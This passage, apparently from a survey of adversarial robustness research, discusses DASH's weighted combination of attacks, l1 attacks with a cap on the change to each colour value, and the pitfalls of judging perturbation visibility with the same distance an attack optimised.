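Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, a paper accepted at the 2026 CVPR conference, leave the search itself to ten existing attacks, including FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and FAB. In each stage, all ten start from the same image, and DASH takes a weighted average of their results, with the unchanged image as an eleventh option. The average becomes the starting image for the next stage. DASH learns the weights by gradient descent on

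1.3 · (probability of the correct class) + 1.0 · (1 − SSIM).

This search adjusts only a few numbers, whereas an ordinary attack adjusts every pixel. Averaging may also improve SSIM directly, because changes partly cancel where two attacks move a pixel in opposite directions and remain where they agree.

On one adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model, DASH succeeded on an average of 99.77% of images across several tests, some of which cleaned the images before classification. DASH's SSIM was 0.944. AdvAD, an attack that uses a diffusion model, succeeded on 79.14% with an SSIM of 0.832.

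SSIM is only a penalty here, so Nafi and colleagues train the weights until SSIM reaches a chosen threshold. Each ℓ∞ attack in the pool can move a pixel by up to 7/255, but every stage starts from the previous stage's output, so two stages could move it by up to 14/255. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimizes ℓ2 length and has no ℓ∞ budget. Because the perturbations can exceed 8/255, a success rate near 100% doesn't refute a claim of robustness at that budget.

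### Limiting the largest change as well as the total

A second norm can rule out some conspicuous perturbations without any perceptual distance in the search. ℓ1 attacks tend to change a few values by a lot, because the budget limits only the total. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, published in October, added a cap c on the change to each colour value:

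‖δ‖₁ ≤ B, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d.

They ran three gradient attacks for ℓ1 (APGD, FMN and SLIDE) on six ordinary models, for a total of 18 settings. The ℓ1 budgets were 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet, well below AutoAttack's usual values. For each setting, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success rate.

A cap of 32/255 or less was enough in all 18 settings. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest change fell by a median of 80%. The effective number of changed values, ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂², nearly tripled. This number is 1 if the whole change falls on one value and 4 if four values share it equally.

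When Shirian and colleagues gave uncapped APGD the same ℓ1 total as the capped attacks on the same ImageNet pictures, its median largest change was 0.457, compared with 0.016 with the cap. The difference was therefore not simply due to the capped attacks using less of the budget.

### Why the search has to know about the cap

Clipping the largest changes after an ordinary ℓ1 attack is simpler than enforcing the cap during the search, but it can miss errors that the cap allows, because it removes part of the perturbation without replacing it. In the two-pixel model, the ℓ1 attack brightens only the second pixel, by 0.125. Clipping this change to a cap of 0.1 leaves the score at 0.1, so the error disappears. A search under the cap brightens the second pixel by 0.1 and then darkens the first by 0.033, which reaches the boundary with a total change of 0.133, within an ℓ1 budget of 0.15.

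Even inside the search, applying the limits one after the other wastes part of the budget. Take the earlier perturbation (0.10, −0.06, 0.01) with an ℓ1 budget of 0.12 and a cap of 0.05. Projecting onto the ℓ1 budget gives (0.08, −0.04, 0), and capping that gives (0.05, −0.04, 0), which has an ℓ1 norm of 0.09. The nearest perturbation that satisfies both limits is (0.05, −0.05, 0.01), which has an ℓ1 norm of 0.11. Shirian and colleagues compute this nearest point exactly. They shrink every entry by the same λ, clip it to the cap and the pixel range, and find the right λ by bisection.

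On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a cap of 16/255, APGD succeeded on 46.7% of images when the perturbation was clipped after the search. Projecting during the search instead raised the success rate by 45 points. FMN succeeded on only 3.8% with clipping, and projecting raised that by 88 points. Clipping probably reduces FMN's success more because FMN looks for the smallest perturbation and stops at the decision boundary, so removing almost any part of the perturbation makes the model classify the image correctly again.

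### How far the cap result goes

The 97% figure is relative to each attack's own uncapped version, which was sometimes weak. On a vision transformer for ImageNet, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. The uncapped attack should have done at least as well, because every capped perturbation is also permitted without the cap. The selected cap of 4/255 gave a success rate of 67.3%, which is 106% of the uncapped rate but only 85% of the best rate.

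More computation reduced a similar gap on a ResNet-50. APGD did 4 points better with a cap of 64/255 than without one after a single run, and 2 points better after five runs.

Adversarially trained models gave mixed results. On two models trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, APGD lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tested, so no single cap suits all models. This loss would be expected if such models resist small changes everywhere, because an ℓ1 attack would then have to rely on large ones.

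On the ImageNet ResNet-50, Shirian and colleagues also computed LPIPS and DISTS for the successful images. The table gives their medians without a cap and with the selected cap.

| Attack | Cap | Success | LPIPS | DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 4/255 | 89.4% → 85.5% | 0.0155 → 0.0049 | 0.0194 → 0.0074 |
| SLIDE | 8/255 | 86.6% → 83.7% | 0.0098 → 0.0073 | 0.0126 → 0.0104 |
| FMN | 8/255 | 90.1% → 88.6% | 0.0041 → 0.0025 | 0.0065 → 0.0044 |

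Both measures also fell when the comparison included only images on which the attack succeeded both with and without the cap, so the drop did not come from leaving out the hardest images. But the distances were already small without the cap. The average RAID image at 8/255 had an LPIPS of 0.09, about six times the largest value here. Shirian and colleagues did not test viewers and do not claim that people would notice the perturbations less.

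### Scoring an attack by the measure it optimised

In the colour-distance table, repeated sign steps give the smallest ℓ∞ size, DDN the smallest ℓ2 length and PerC-AL the smallest colour distance. Each attack does best on the measure it was designed to keep small. This shows that the searches worked, but not which attack's perturbations are hardest to see.

Measuring an attack with the same distance it minimizes can make its images seem less visible than they are, because the search favours images whose visibility the distance underestimates. Suppose people find 100 adversarial images equally visible, but an imperfect measure gives them distances between 0.7 and 1.3. A search that minimizes the measure returns an image near 0.7, while a search that ignores it returns one near 1.0 on average. The first image then seems about 30% less visible, although people see no difference in visibility.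 CIEDE2000 ignores how colours are arranged, so minimizing it in PerC-AL does not discourage conspicuous patterns of small colour differences. Zhao and colleagues support their claim with example pictures that they judged themselves.

This circularity objection applies when a distance is used as a proxy for what people see, but not when DDN's ℓ2 lengths are used to count how many images a model gets right within an ℓ2 budget, because the length is then the quantity of interest.

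The choice of network for computing the distance affects measured robustness most directly when that network is also the classifier under attack. Laidlaw and colleagues ran LPA on one PAT model twice, measuring distance first with AlexNet and then with the model's own features. AlexNet's distances tend to be about twice as large, so a limit of 0.5 under AlexNet should be similar to a limit of 0.25 under the model's own features. Accuracy fell to 2.4% in the first test but only to 53.8% in the second. An attack that changes the model's answer has to change the model's features, and in the second test those changes count against the limit. A model could therefore look robust because its own features react strongly to small changes in the image. Laidlaw and colleagues use AlexNet in their main evaluations so that every model is tested with the same measure.

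A measure that the search did not use gives better evidence of how visible a perturbation is. DASH optimises SSIM, so its lead over AdvAD of about 0.015 in LPIPS is better evidence than its lead of about 0.11 in SSIM, though nobody has shown that people would notice an LPIPS difference of that size. The drop in LPIPS and DISTS in the cap study is stronger evidence in this respect, because the attacks used neither measure. But learned measures share some of their mistakes. Perturbations that Ghildyal and Liu made to fool one version of LPIPS also reversed many rankings by another version and by DISTS.

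Asking people avoids the problem, but only Laidlaw and colleagues report a controlled test among these studies. At the medium limits, viewers noticed PPGD's changes in 9% of pairs and ℓ2 changes in 12%. On the model trained against ℓ2 perturbations, PPGD lowered accuracy to 22.0% and the ℓ2 attack to 41.0%. This suggests that searching under LPIPS can find more errors without making the changes easier to see. However, the ℓ2 images shown to viewers were made against an ℓ2-trained model, while the PPGD images were made against a PAT model. A direct test would show viewers PPGD images made against the ℓ2-trained model.
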